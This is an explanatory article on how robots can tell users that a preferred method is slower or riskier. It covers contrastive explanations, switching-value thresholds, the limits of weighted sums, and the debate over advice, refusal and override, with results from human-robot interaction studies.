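# How robots can tell users that a preferred method is less safe or less effective

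## When a user's preferred method is less safe or less effective

Robots that work with people can usually do the same task in several ways. A mobile robot can cross a building by a short corridor full of obstacles or by a longer clear one, and a robot arm can hand over a part quickly or gently. The user often has a preferred method, meaning the one they ask for or would choose unprompted. Sometimes the robot calculates that this method is slower, riskier or more likely to fail than another. Researchers in human-robot interaction and automated planning (the part of computer science concerned with working out sequences of actions) study what the robot should then tell the user, when it may decline, and whether it may ever act against an instruction. A difficulty throughout this research is that an explanation can help a person choose well or simply get them to do what the robot recommends,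 and it is hard to tell from the outside which has happened.

In an example with invented numbers, an assistive arm carries a bowl of hot soup to a person who cannot fetch it. If the arm moves fast, the trip takes 40 seconds and the soup spills on 4 trips in 100. If it moves slowly, the trip takes 65 seconds and the soup spills on 1 trip in 100. The user prefers the fast trip, and we can't tell from these numbers alone whether that is a mistake.

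### How a robot compares two methods

To compare methods, the robot needs a model of the task, usually a Markov decision process. This model lists the situations the robot can be in, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one situation to another, and the cost of each step. ("Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present situation, not on how the robot got there.) A planner uses the model to compute a policy, a rule that determines what the robot does in each situation, such as moving at half speed while the bowl is full and stopping if someone steps in front. The fast carry and the slow carry are two policies. Because chance affects every trip, the planner compares them by their expected results, the averages over many trips.

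Cost normally has several ingredients. Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, use the term quality attribute for each thing by which people judge a plan, such as travel time or expected collisions. Their cost function multiplies each quality attribute by a weight and adds up the results. For the soup, let k be the number of seconds of waiting that would be as bad as one spill. Then the two methods cost

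- fast: 40 + 0.04k
- slow: 65 + 0.01k

and they come out equal when k is about 833 seconds, or 14 minutes. A user who would rather wait a quarter of an hour than have a spill should want the slow carry. A user who eats over a tray on a tiled floor, and reckons a spill at five minutes of wiping, is right to want the fast one. The arm's sensors can estimate the 4 in 100. They can't supply k.

One option dominates another if it is better on at least one quality attribute and at least as good on all the rest. An option is Pareto-optimal if no other option dominates it, so improving it in one respect makes it worse in another. Both ways of carrying the soup are Pareto-optimal, so choosing either one means giving something up.

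A contrastive explanation tells the user why the robot did one thing instead of a particular alternative. Sukkerd and colleagues generate theirs from a template. For an arm that has chosen to carry soup slowly, the explanation would read roughly: "I could save 25 seconds by carrying the soup fast. This would raise the chance of a spill from 1 in 100 to 4 in 100. I decided against it because the time saved is not worth the extra spills." The first two sentences give information, while the third is a justification, an explanation meant to persuade the user that a recommendation is right. The justification depends entirely on the robot's value of k.

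### Dominated requests, trade-offs and safety limits

Suppose the user asks the arm to go the long way round the table, which takes 70 seconds and still spills 4 times in 100. The slow direct carry is better on both counts. If the user cares only about time and spills, the request is a mistake, and a sentence of information should correct it. But an option is dominated only relative to a list of quality attributes. The user may want the long route because it keeps hot soup away from a sleeping child, which the planner's list doesn't include. If that attribute were added, the long route might be Pareto-optimal. So when a robot finds that a request is dominated, it has some reason to ask what its list is missing.

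The request for a fast direct carry is a real trade-off, and whether it is a good choice depends on what the user values.

A request can also conflict with a safety constraint, a fixed limit that the robot may not cross whatever the user prefers. For example, the arm might have a top speed for moving open hot liquid above someone's lap. No value of k can override that limit, because it isn't part of the weighted sum. *Text2Interaction* (Thumm, Agia and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that works this way. A language model turns the user's spoken wishes into settings for how fast, soft or precise the arm should be, and a lower-level controller follows the international safety standards for industrial robots. In one mode, the controller lets the arm move briskly if the user asks, but guarantees that it stops completely before it could touch a person.

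A robot can treat a user's preferences as flexible. Canal, Torras and Alenyà (2021), in *Are Preferences Useful for Better Assistance?*, tested robot arms that feed people, fit their shoes and help them into a jacket. Their planner penalizes actions that go against a user's preference but can still choose them. So the robot may speak even to a user who chose "never" for speech, for instance to announce that it will hold the spoon still and wait instead of putting it in the user's mouth.

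### Preferring lower performance need not be a mistake

People who work beside a robot may prefer a slower one, though engineers tend to count it as worse. Hostettler, Mayer and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Adaptive Industrial Robots*, had 16 people build small Lego models beside an industrial arm that came to collect them. In one version, the arm always moved at full speed. In the other, it slowed to 80, 50 or 30 percent of that speed as the person came nearer, and steered around anyone who came very close. The adaptive arm averaged 67 percent of full speed, which the researchers equate to a potential productivity loss of 32.74 percent, but 15 of the 16 participants preferred it. Participants also reported a lower workload with the adaptive arm, 8.36 against 9.65 on a standard questionnaire, and one described slower movement in return for less stress as "a good trade-off".

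Three of those 15 added that they would probably prefer the full-speed arm if the performance target were high. Both preferences are reasonable, because slowness matters more when the target is high. But the arm collected each model after exactly 35 seconds in both versions, so participants judged the slower arm without ever losing time to it. We also can't infer much about a factory shift based on 16 people from a university, most of them new to robot arms.

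These participants chose their methods partly for comfort. A motion can be geometrically safe but still unpleasant or hard to interpret, a distinction that motivated the 111-person study in *Safe, Fluent and Acceptable Motion Generation and Execution for Human-Robot Interaction* (2026). Users may also value having their preferences followed. Canal and colleagues asked 30 volunteers whether the interaction was more pleasant when the robot used their chosen preferences. Agreement averaged 4.02 out of 5 for tasks where one of the two runs had used them, and 3.27 where neither had. This is weak support, because the question was somewhat leading and the volunteers were able-bodied adults aged 20 to 39.

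In *Robot Navigation in Risky, Crowded Environments*, Suresh, Taylor and colleagues (2023) asked 82 people to imagine shopping for a grocery delivery service during the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants could take one of three paths from the store entrance to the milk. The shortest took 5 minutes and carried the highest risk that a sick person would cough on the shopper, the longest took 20 minutes and carried the lowest risk, and the third took 10 minutes and carried a risk in between. Over nine rounds, the researchers varied how many sick people stood on each path, how ill they were and how likely they were to cough. They then asked participants how heavily they had relied on each factor. When the researchers averaged the three risk factors and compared them with time, the mean weighting was 59.2 percent for risk and 40.8 percent for time.

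The average hides most of what matters. Individual weightings ran the whole way from 0 to 100 percent, with a standard deviation of 30 points, so a robot that planned for the mean would misjudge a great many of these people. Their choices also leaned the other way from their stated weights. On a scale where 0 means always taking the safest path and 1 means always taking the fastest and riskiest, the mean was 0.60. That is no contradiction, since someone can take infection seriously and still think 15 minutes worth the risk, but it is a warning against reading a person's trade-offs off a form. A standard questionnaire on risk-taking showed no relation to the paths people chose. (The participants were 21 to 32 years old, mostly engineers, and the coughing was imaginary.)

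Meng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PATH*, found similar variety in people driving a real vehicle. Fifteen operators steered it by remote control over a hillside near Beijing, where they could take longer routes with gentle slopes or direct ones over ground as steep as 30 degrees. A questionnaire sorted the operators into 4 aggressive, 6 neutral and 5 conservative drivers. The researchers then trained a system to recommend routes and speeds to suit each type:

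| Setting | Average recommended speed | Smallest clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 1.07 m/s | 0.18 m |
| Neutral | 0.68 m/s | 0.35 m |
| Conservative | 0.43 m/s | 0.62 m |

On average, the aggressive setting's routes differed by 0.17 metres from those an aggressive operator had driven, and by 0.58 metres from those a conservative operator had driven. So here a questionnaire did predict behaviour, perhaps because it asked about control and efficiency in operating a machine, whereas Suresh and colleagues had asked about risk in life generally. But the comparison used only one test driver of each type.

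*User-specific, Adaptable Safety Controllers Facilitate User Adoption in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Prabhakar and Billard, 2022), a position paper without an experiment, suggests that users may tolerate more risk as they get used to a robot. It also points out that a robot can drive away risk-tolerant users by being too cautious and cautious users by seeming reckless, and it proposes personal safety limits on top of the baseline ones. In *Integrating Perceptions* (2025), however, perceived safety stayed stable over repeated trials, so a robot probably shouldn't count on a cautious user accepting more risk with experience. Perceived safety did differ with a person's role, and people who interacted more closely with the robot tolerated closer approach than the others.

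### Where disagreements come from

Often the user does not know what the robot can sense or do. The arm's gripper may detect that the bowl is full to the brim while the user, in the next room, thinks it is half full. Bhat and Shi (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, created this kind of gap in an experiment. Participants searched 40 sites in a simulated town for gunmen, and at each site an automated adviser recommended whether to use an armoured robot. Using the robot added about 15 seconds, while meeting a gunman without it reduced health by 5 points. The adviser had prior information about the danger at every site that the participants never saw, so its advice could be well founded even when it looked wrong to them. Either side can settle such a disagreement by sharing facts the other lacks. The user, for example, may know that a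 visitor is about to open the kitchen door.

Facts won't settle a disagreement when the user and the robot weigh the same consequences differently. Bhat and Shi give the human and the robot separate weights for lost health and lost time, which each adds into a weighted sum. The two can therefore agree on every probability in the town and still disagree about whether to spend the 15 seconds.

The robot may instead have misread the user's goal. Bhat and Shi compared a robot that assumed participants weighed health against time as it did with one that learned their weights from their choices and adopted them. In an experiment with 24 people, where the learning robot started with no data on people's weights, average trust on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.42 for the assuming robot and 0.65 for the adapting one. In another with 30 people, where earlier data had supplied a good starting estimate, the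 advantage disappeared (0.73 and 0.72). In simulations reported in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), matching the human's values improved trust only when the task was high in risk.

In the 24-person experiment, participants followed the adapting robot's advice at 35.6 of 40 sites on average, against 28.2 for the assuming robot. Yet team performance, which Bhat and Shi scored by each participant's own stated priorities, did not improve significantly (51.6 against 45.9). A sample of 24 could easily miss a modest gain, so the experiment leaves open whether the greater compliance improved outcomes.

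A robot can also misread users by assuming that they weigh an outcome in proportion to its probability, as most methods for learning what people want do. Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, point to behavioural evidence that people overweight rare bad events. In their preliminary experiments on robot navigation, a learning method that allowed for this recovered the goals of risk-sensitive users substantially better than one that didn't. Suppose a user turns down the fast soup. A robot that assumes plain averages concludes that avoiding one spill is worth more than 14 minutes to this person, when a 4 in 100 chance may simply feel bigger than it is. Suresh and colleagues found that none of their 82 participants chose by expected risk in every round. They also report that prospect theory, the standard model of such distortions, fitted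 the choices best. This counts for less than it seems, because they credited prospect theory with the best of three fits, two of which were its rivals' own, so it could not have done worse than them. It's unclear whether the robot should treat an overweighted risk as an error to correct or as a fear that the user is entitled to.

### Advice, refusal and override

When a robot gives advice, it tells the user how the preferred method is less safe or less effective, may recommend another, and then does what the user decides. When it refuses, it does not carry out the request. When it overrides the user, it acts against their current instruction or control input, for example by slowing the arm while the user pushes the joystick forward. Overrides occur mainly in shared control, where the robot's movement combines the user's input with its own. A refusal leaves the user time to ask why, find another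 way, or, in some systems, overrule the robot and make it carry out the request. An override happens while the arm is moving, and the user may not notice that the robot is steering.

Bhat and Shi describe simulations by Milli and colleagues in which a robot that acted on its estimate of a person's underlying preferences served an imperfectly rational person better than one that followed orders literally. This is an argument against a simple rule that robots should give advice about dominated requests and trade-offs, and refuse or override only when a safety constraint applies. On this view, a robot might be right to override a user even in an ordinary trade-off. But the argument depends on the estimate being good, and a robot with a poor estimate has no obvious way to know that it is poor. The argument also gives no weight to people's wish to decide for themselves.

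That wish seems to be strongest where the stakes are highest. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, asked 21 people to rank four kinds of household robot for different chores. (Sense of agency is the feeling of controlling what happens.) For watering plants or fetching the mail, participants were happy with robots that acted on their own. For preparing a snack for a child with allergies, or fetching medication after surgery, they overwhelmingly ranked the robot they steered themselves first and the fully autonomous one last. The survey only described the robots, and the participants were mostly young women at one American university. Earlier work cited in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017) found that users preferred more assistance on difficult tasks, even though it left them less control. These findings can both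 be true, because a task can be easy but dangerous to get wrong, like fetching the right pill bottle. If Yang and colleagues are right, people most resent a robot stepping in on the tasks where it has the best reasons to do so.

### What makes a choice informed

Yang and colleagues borrow the term "robot-mediated paternalism" for the danger that a robot acts for the user's supposed benefit when the user is unaware of the aim or disagrees with it. The alternative is to let the user make an informed choice, knowing the options, their likely consequences and how certain the robot's assessment is, with the freedom to keep the preferred method.

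To make an informed choice about the soup, the user has to know that a slow carry exists, that it takes 25 more seconds, and that it avoids 3 spills in 100. The user should also know whether "4 in 100" comes from thousands of trips or a couple of dozen. If the user says "fast, please", the arm has to carry the soup fast and not raise the matter again at every meal. Under these conditions, a user who still says "fast" has made an informed choice, while one who switches to slow because the robot sounded certain has not, even if slow was the better option for them. Counting how often users take a robot's advice therefore can't show whether the advice helped them choose. In a more demanding test, Sukkerd and colleagues asked people to judge whether their navigating robot's plan was the best available for a given set of preferences.

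People seem to want much of this information. In the grocery study, 73 of the 82 participants were interested in robots that explain themselves and 8 were not. Speech was the most popular channel, with 62 mentions, and 60 participants brought up visual or mathematical displays such as arrows, pie charts or a picture of the weights behind a decision. Twenty-six wanted to hear which factors influenced the decision. One asked for "the top options the robot considered" and the reason for its final choice, which is close to the definition above. The same participant thought speech "could get annoying" if the robot talked about its route all the time. Sixty-nine participants would also have liked the robot to know how they were planning their own paths, though 14 saw no point in explaining themselves to a machine and expected it to adapt to them.

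## Comparing the alternatives in terms the user cares about

A planner chooses between the two ways of carrying soup by comparing one score for each. If the arm's designer has decided that a spill is as bad as 1,200 seconds of waiting, the slow carry scores 65 + 0.01 × 1,200 = 77 and the fast carry scores 40 + 0.04 × 1,200 = 88, so the arm chooses the slow carry for its lower score. Hearing "77 against 88" wouldn't help the person waiting for the soup, because the scores combine seconds and spills using a weighting that person never agreed to. Sukkerd and colleagues' method keeps the quality attributes separate from the start, so the robot can report each one in its own terms and then say what a different plan would gain and lose.

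### A separate total for each attribute

Their example is a robot that drives through a building and should arrive quickly, avoid collisions and not disturb people. The designer labels each location as public, semi-private or private, and labels each stretch between locations with its length and density of obstacles. A separate function for each quality attribute uses these labels to calculate how much a single action adds on average, such as the seconds of travel or the chance of a collision.

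How the robot words an attribute depends on how people measure it:

| Type of attribute | Example | How the robot reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Count of events | Collisions | An expected number, such as 0.8 collisions |
| Standard measurement | Travel time | An expected amount, such as 10 minutes |
| Non-standard measurement | Intrusiveness | How often each degree occurs, such as "somewhat intrusive" at 2 locations |

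Intrusiveness has no natural unit, so the designer has to invent penalties that let the planner weigh it, perhaps 1 for entering a semi-private room and 3 for a private one. But a user can't interpret an expected intrusiveness of 2.4, so the robot instead reports the expected number of times it will be somewhat or very intrusive.

To find the total for a whole plan, the planner adds up the amounts along the way. Let π be the policy and Qᵢ(s, a) the amount of attribute i that action a adds in situation s. The expected total from s onwards is

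Jᵢ(s) = Qᵢ(s, π(s)) + Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) × Jᵢ(s′)

This is what the next action adds, plus what is still to come, averaged over every situation s′ the action might lead to. If we divide the fast carry of the soup into four 10-second legs, each leg adds 0.01 expected spills. At the start of the last leg, 10 seconds and 0.01 expected spills remain. At the start of the leg before it, 20 seconds and 0.02 remain, and at the start of the trip, 40 seconds and 0.04 remain.

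The planner's cost for an action is the weighted sum C(s, a) = Σ kᵢ × Qᵢ(s, a), where kᵢ is the weight on attribute i. The planner also has a separate total for each attribute, so the robot can always report the 40 seconds and the 0.04 spills to the user without the weights.

### Finding an alternative worth mentioning

A contrast needs something to contrast with, and a building may offer thousands of routes. Sukkerd and colleagues narrow these down by taking one attribute at a time. For each, the planner looks for a policy that improves that attribute by a set amount while giving up as little as possible on the others. If the robot's chosen plan scores Dᵢ on attribute i and the designer wants an improvement of δᵢ, the planner solves

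minimise Σⱼ≠ᵢ kⱼ × Jⱼ + kᵢ′ × Jᵢ, subject to Jᵢ ≤ θᵢ, where θᵢ = Dᵢ − δᵢ

The limit θᵢ forces the improvement, and the planner minimizes the sum to keep losses elsewhere as small as possible. The weight kᵢ′ is small, so it matters only when two policies are nearly tied on everything else.

Suppose the soup arm also has a middle speed, which takes 55 seconds and spills 3 times in 100. The arm has chosen the slow carry, and the designer asks for an alternative that saves 10 seconds. The planner looks for the policy with the fewest spills among those that take at most 55 seconds, and finds the middle carry. If the designer asks for 20 seconds, only the fast carry qualifies. If the designer asks for a very small saving, the alternative tends to be so similar to the original that the user learns nothing from comparing them. If the designer asks for 30 seconds, the planner finds nothing, because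 no carry takes 35 seconds or less. To avoid this, Sukkerd and colleagues let the planner miss the limit at a penalty, as long as the alternative still improves on the chosen plan. With a steep enough penalty, the planner would offer the fast carry here too.

The standard way of solving such problems can produce a policy that chooses between actions at random. An arm that carried the soup fast on 40 percent of trips and slowly on the rest would average 55 seconds and 0.022 spills. That looks better than the middle carry's 55 seconds and 0.03 spills, but any single trip would be either fast or slow. Sukkerd and colleagues rule such policies out by adding yes-or-no variables that allow only one action in each situation. They do this because fixed policies are easier to describe and because a robot with a goal to reach often carries out its plan only once.

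If no policy improves an attribute, the robot says that its plan is already the best available in that respect, so the user sees at most one alternative per attribute. The robot's weights barely affect which alternative that is when time and spills are the only attributes, but they matter when there are three or more, because the sum still uses them for everything except attribute i. A user who asks about faster routes will hear about the one that suits the robot's weights for collisions and privacy, though another fast route might suit the user better.

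### Stating a threshold instead of a verdict

The sentence template ends with the verdict that the improvement "is not worth" the deterioration. For the soup, the user can infer from this verdict only that the arm treats a spill as worse than a certain number of seconds of delay. The robot can calculate that number by dividing the 25 seconds saved by the 0.03 expected spills added, which gives 833 seconds per spill. This calculation doesn't use the robot's own weights. The arm could therefore leave out the verdict and let the user decide by saying: "Carrying it fast saves 25 seconds but spills about 3 more times in 100. Fast is better for you if you would rather deal with a spill than wait 14 minutes." The same division works for an example that Sukkerd and colleagues give, in which the robot turns down a route that is 5 minutes shorter because it would add 0.4 expected collisions. That decision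 is right only for users who think a collision is worse than 12.5 minutes of delay.

Economists call such a threshold a switching value. *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British government's guide to appraising public spending, tells officials to calculate switching values for the option they prefer and to present them with the results. When a benefit has no price, officials can work out how much it would have to be worth to justify the proposal, and explain whether past evidence makes that value likely. A robot could do the same. If the arm has a record that the last few spills each took about six minutes to clean up, it can mention this next to the 14 minutes, and the user can decide whether cleaning is all that matters about a spill.

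One number is enough because the soup has two attributes. Wohlrab, Cámara and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining quality attribute tradeoffs in automated planning for self-adaptive systems*, worked through a small case with three. A robot can take a shorter route through a private and a semi-private room, or a longer public one that is more heavily obstructed. They score each attribute as a fraction, where 0 is as bad as the worst route available and 1 is a cost of zero:

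| Route | Time | Collisions | Intrusiveness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the rooms | 0.147 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.215 |
| Public | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.333 |

If a user says that time, collisions and intrusiveness matter equally, the robot chooses the public route, although it is worse on time and collisions. If those two keep equal weights, the choice changes once the weight on intrusiveness falls from a third to just under a quarter. Few people could say whether their own weight is above or below that threshold, and Wohlrab and colleagues see the example as a sign of how hard it is to choose weights even for a tiny problem. The robot could still give a threshold for one attribute at a time, but it would have to assume something about the user's other weights.

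### Whether the explanations improved people's judgement

Sukkerd and colleagues recruited 106 online workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk and analysed the answers of 99, excluding seven who failed an arithmetic check or an easy test question. Each participant received a cost profile to treat as their own preferences, which set a dollar amount for each unit of travel time, collisions and intrusiveness (for instance, $1 per second). They then saw three building maps, each showing the robot's proposed route, and judged whether that route was the best available for their profile. The route was the best one in half of the scenarios, and in the rest the robot had planned with different priorities.

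All participants saw the route on the map with its expected time, collisions and intrusiveness. The 50 people in the explanation group also saw one to three alternatives, each with a template-based explanation of what it would gain and lose and why the robot had rejected it. The other 49 had to work out for themselves whether a better route existed.

Across the 297 answers, the odds of a correct judgement were 3.8 times higher with explanations (95 percent confidence interval 2.03 to 7.12). When the robot's priorities differed from the participant's, the odds were 0.36 times what they were when the priorities matched. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Sukkerd and colleagues mistakenly treat the odds as probabilities in their discussion, where they describe people with explanations as 3.8 times more likely to be correct. Knol, Duijnhoven and colleagues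 (2011), in *Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios*, warn that an odds ratio can greatly overstate a difference in probability when the outcome occurs more than 10 percent of the time. In a malaria-testing example from *Relative Measures of Association for Binary Outcomes*, an odds ratio of 2.7 meant that people were 1.45 times as likely to take a test.

The regression coefficients allow a conversion. For a typical participant and question, the log of the odds is 0.75, plus 1.34 with explanations, minus 1.01 when priorities differ. With matching priorities and no explanation, the odds are e^0.75 ≈ 2.1 to 1, a probability of 2.1 / 3.1, or 68 percent. The other cells follow in the same way, and the regressions for confidence and for a combined score give the remaining rows:

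| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, priorities matched | 68% | 89% |
| Correct, priorities differed | 44% | 75% |
| Confidence (0 to 4), matched | 2.83 | 3.25 |
| Confidence (0 to 4), differed | 2.82 | 3.24 |
| Combined score (−4 to 4), matched | 0.86 | 2.58 |
| Combined score (−4 to 4), differed | −0.24 | 1.48 |

So people with explanations were about 1.3 times as likely to be right when priorities matched and 1.7 times as likely when they differed. These ratios are well below 3.8, but the effect is still large. The estimate is imprecise, though, because the confidence interval would put the 75 percent figure between 61 and 85 percent if the other coefficients are held fixed.

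The percentages suggest that explanations helped people choose and didn't just win their agreement. Participants were right to accept the robot's route when their priorities matched the robot's, and to reject it when they differed. Without explanations, they accepted 68 percent of the good routes and 56 percent of the bad ones, so they could hardly tell the two apart. With explanations, they accepted 89 percent of the good routes and 25 percent of the bad ones. Explanations that were merely persuasive would have raised both figures. The robot always told participants that the alternatives weren't worth it, so many of them must have used its figures to reach the opposite conclusion.

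This is the best evidence so far that such an explanation can inform a choice, but it has limits. Sukkerd and colleagues assumed in their regression that explanations multiplied the odds equally in both kinds of scenario. They found no significant evidence against this, but 297 answers might be too few to reveal a moderate difference. The experiment also can't separate the effect of seeing the alternatives from that of hearing the verdict, because the explanation group always got both. I expect the alternatives accounted for most of the effect, since a participant with a calculator could price each one.

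The confidence results are more worrying. Confidence rose by 0.42 points with explanations, which was reasonable given the better answers, but it was practically the same whether or not the robot shared the participant's priorities. So people probably felt some confidence when they accepted a bad route, as they still did for a quarter of bad routes after an explanation. The combined score, which rewards confidence in right answers and penalizes it in wrong ones, was below zero for people who got no explanation from a robot with different priorities.

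### Preferences that people bring with them

Unlike participants with a cost profile, real users mostly can't look up the right choice, and may find out what they want only when they see what they would have to give up for it. In *Improving User Specifications for Robot Behavior through Active Preference Learning* (Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues, 2019), 31 people wrote their own traffic rules for a transport robot on a map of an industrial facility. Each person drew between 10 and 38 rules, using one-way roads, slow zones and areas to avoid. The robot began by obeying all of them. Then, up to 20 times, the system showed the participant the current route beside an alternative that was faster or broke different rules, and the participant picked one. The weight on a rule was the time saving that would make breaking it acceptable, the same kind of quantity as the soup's 833 seconds.

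All but one participant accepted at least some alternatives, and the robot's tasks became about 14 percent faster on average. The people whose rules had slowed the robot most gained the most time. Many of these users had evidently not known how much their rules would slow the robot, and they changed their minds when they found out, without the robot arguing for the alternatives. It is less certain whether they ended up with better rules. The study measured the robot's speed and its predictability, which fell, but had no independent record of what each person valued.

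The study also shows some limits of the weighted sum. Four of the 31 participants gave answers that no fixed set of weights could explain. Some participants rejected a route because it broke both a major rule and a minor one, although they would have accepted the minor violation, and they had no way to tell the system this. Almost half wanted to change their rules during the process.

### Mistakes in the model

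The threshold of 833 seconds depends on the difference between two small probabilities, so modest errors in either can change it a lot. If the fast carry really spills 2 times in 100, the difference is 0.01 and the threshold rises to 2,500 seconds, or 42 minutes. If it spills 7 times in 100, the threshold falls to about 7 minutes. A user who would wait a quarter of an hour to avoid a spill should choose the slow carry if the arm's original figures are right, but the fast carry if its true spill rate is 2 in 100. If the arm's data only support a range, it would be more honest to say "somewhere between 7 and 42 minutes", but the template has no slot for a range.

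The experiment could not reveal this problem, because Sukkerd and colleagues used the robot's own model both to write the explanations and to mark the answers. The 89 percent is therefore how often people judged correctly when the figures were true. If the figures were false, the same explanations would presumably lead people to the wrong answer and make them more confident in it.

### What averages hide

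An expected total of 0.8 collisions per trip could mean one bump on most trips, or eight bumps on one trip in ten. In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone (2017) ask whether passengers would be happy in a self-driving car if they heard that on average it doesn't crash. Planning for the worst case is too cautious, since a car that had to rule out any chance of a crash could never drive. They recommend measures between the average and the worst case. Their main example is conditional value at risk, which is the average over the worst outcomes, such as the worst 1 percent.

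Suppose one way of carrying the soup spills 4 times in 100 trips, and each spill takes 300 seconds to wipe up. Another way spills once in 1,000 trips, but onto someone's lap, which the user considers as bad as losing 12,000 seconds. Both have an expected loss of 12 seconds per trip. In the worst 1 percent of trips, though, the average loss is 300 seconds for the first method and 1,200 for the second. A limit of 1 spill in 100 trips would still rule out the harmless method and permit the dangerous one, because it doesn't account for how bad a spill is. The simplest repair within the method of Sukkerd and colleagues is to treat scalds as a separate quality attribute, so that the robot has to mention them, but this works only for disasters that the designer has thought of.

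A related problem arises when the user's preferences concern whole trips. A user might want the soup within a minute and have no use for it later. An arm that tosses a coin and goes fast half the time averages 52.5 seconds, which is within the limit, but half of its trips take 65 seconds and fail. To serve this user, the planner has to value each complete outcome first and then average, as *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) recommends for preferences about risk or fairness. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) suggests averaging first when the same user relies on a policy many times and the results accumulate, and valuing each outcome first when the policy will run only a few times. Someone who has soup every day for a year can sensibly think of the fast carry as 11 more spills in exchange for two and a half hours saved, but a guest who has it once gets either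 a spill or no spill. The order makes no difference with a plain weighted sum, so the problem affects only users whose preferences don't fit one.

### What weighted sums leave out

The middle carry, at 55 seconds and 3 spills in 100, is Pareto-optimal, since it is faster than the slow carry and spills less than the fast one. Yet a planner that minimises a weighted sum of time and spills will never choose it. Its sum is 55 + 0.03k, which is lower than the fast carry's only if k is above 1,500 and lower than the slow carry's only if k is below 500, and k cannot be both. But a user who needs the soup within a minute and badly wants to avoid spills should choose this carry.

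Wilde, Smith and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Scalarizing Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems using Weighted Maximization*, show the same gap for a robot that passes two obstacles and trades path length against how close it comes to them. The weighted sum found only a small part of the Pareto-optimal paths, whatever the weights. They propose judging each plan by its worst weighted attribute instead. If one spill per 100 trips counts as 15 seconds, the fast carry scores the larger of 40 and 60, the middle one the larger of 55 and 45, and the slow one the larger of 65 and 15. The middle carry has the lowest score, 55, so the rule selects it. With suitable weights this rule can reach any Pareto-optimal plan, but finding the best path on a large map becomes much harder computationally. The rule also has no constant rate of exchange between seconds and spills, so the arm could no longer give the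 user a single threshold. Robot planners still commonly use the weighted sum, according to *Efficient Multi-Objective Planning with Weighted Maximization Using Large Neighbourhood Search* (2026), which gives the example of an indoor robot that can't find a path between obstacles because it uses the weighted sum.

This gap affects Sukkerd and colleagues' explanations less than the plans being explained. Their search for alternatives sets a limit on one attribute, and with a limit of 55 seconds it finds the middle carry, as before. So the robot may describe a good option to the user that it would never have chosen.

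Even complete totals can miss what the user cares about. *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (2026) points out that two policies can have almost the same totals but behave very differently, and proposes a way to flag such pairs for a person to review. For example, two carries might both take 65 seconds and spill once in 100 attempts, but one might pass behind the user's head. Sukkerd and colleagues reduce this danger by drawing every route on the map, which is easy for a building but harder for an arm's movement in space. Few methods explain such trade-offs, and *TREX* (2026) criticizes existing ones for mostly summarizing totals or picking out notable moments. It tries instead to trace a trade-off to recognizable stretches of the robot's behaviour.

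### Giving reasons for single moves

*Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations* (Chen, Boggess and Feng, 2020) explains individual moves rather than comparing whole plans. A robot crosses a grid of streets, and at each square the method compares the available moves. In one example, the robot can go east or south from square 10. Each move succeeds 90 percent of the time and otherwise leaves the robot where it is. The expected distance to the destination is 6.666 squares from square 10, 5.555 from the next square east, and 9.999 from the next square south. That gives 0.9 × 5.555 + 0.1 × 6.666 ≈ 5.67 for going east and about 9.67 for going south.

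The 4-square difference is more than the user's threshold (zero in this example), so square 10 counts as a critical state, a place where the choice matters. The robot may then explain only the moves at critical states. It can justify a move by its effect on the result, as in "We move east at grid 10 because it leads to the shortest route," or by the flexibility it preserves. The method measures flexibility by counting the options left at later critical states. Here, going east leaves four options and going south leaves two.

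These sentences are shorter than those of Sukkerd and colleagues and easier to take in on the move. But they give an advantage without showing how large it is, and they leave out what the user gives up. Someone who would happily travel an extra square to avoid cyclists can't tell from "the shortest route" whether that is possible. By the definitions used here, such a sentence is closer to a justification than to the information a user needs to make an informed choice.

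Chen and colleagues showed 100 people on Mechanical Turk three maps, each with seven types of explanation (including none), and asked them to rate their understanding of the information and their trust that it was correct. Adding a reason about either results or flexibility to a bare statement of the move raised understanding. The reason about results also raised trust considerably, but the one about flexibility barely did. Explaining only the critical moves saved people time but lowered both understanding and trust. The full version, which combined critical moves with both reasons, did not raise understanding, although the researchers had predicted it would. A plain list of every move was preferred by 57.7 percent of people, and the list of critical moves by 26.3 percent. People chose the full version 28.7 percent of the time, compared with 20.7 to 27 percent for versions with a single feature,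 so combining the features gained little.

People liked the longer list, which is a reason to show users the entire route, even where most of it involves no real decision. The trust ratings are harder to use because participants had no preferences to apply and could not find out that a route was wrong for them. A robot with the wrong priorities could therefore have earned the same trust by calling its route the shortest.

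## Answering “Why not do it my way?”

Sukkerd and colleagues' robot chooses which alternatives to mention, so it may never mention the method a user has in mind. Asking "Why not do it my way?" lets the user choose the alternative. To answer, the robot can add the user's idea to its planning problem as a requirement, plan again, and compare the new plan with the original.

### Planning again with the user's idea built in

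Cashmore, Collins and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service*, built a program that wraps around an existing planner and does this in six steps:

1. It takes in the task, the planner's model, the current plan and the user's question.
2. It turns the question into a constraint and writes this into a copy of the model.
3. The original planner solves the altered problem.
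4. The program checks the new plan against the unaltered model, to confirm that the robot could really carry it out.
5. It shows the user which actions the two plans share, which ones differ, and how the costs compare.
6. The user can ask another question about either plan.

The constraint depends on the question. "Why do A?" leads to a constraint that forbids action A, and "Why not B?" leads to one that requires action B. Other questions lead to constraints that fix the order of two actions or limit an action to a time window.

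In their example, two warehouse robots, Tom and Jerry, have to move one pallet from shelf 3 to shelf 6 and another from shelf 6 to shelf 1. A robot must scan a shelf before either of them can unload there, and it can't scan while holding a pallet. The original plan takes 20.0 units of time. Tom drives to shelf 6, scans it and leaves for shelf 1 without the pallet that needs to go there. The user asks why Tom doesn't take it.

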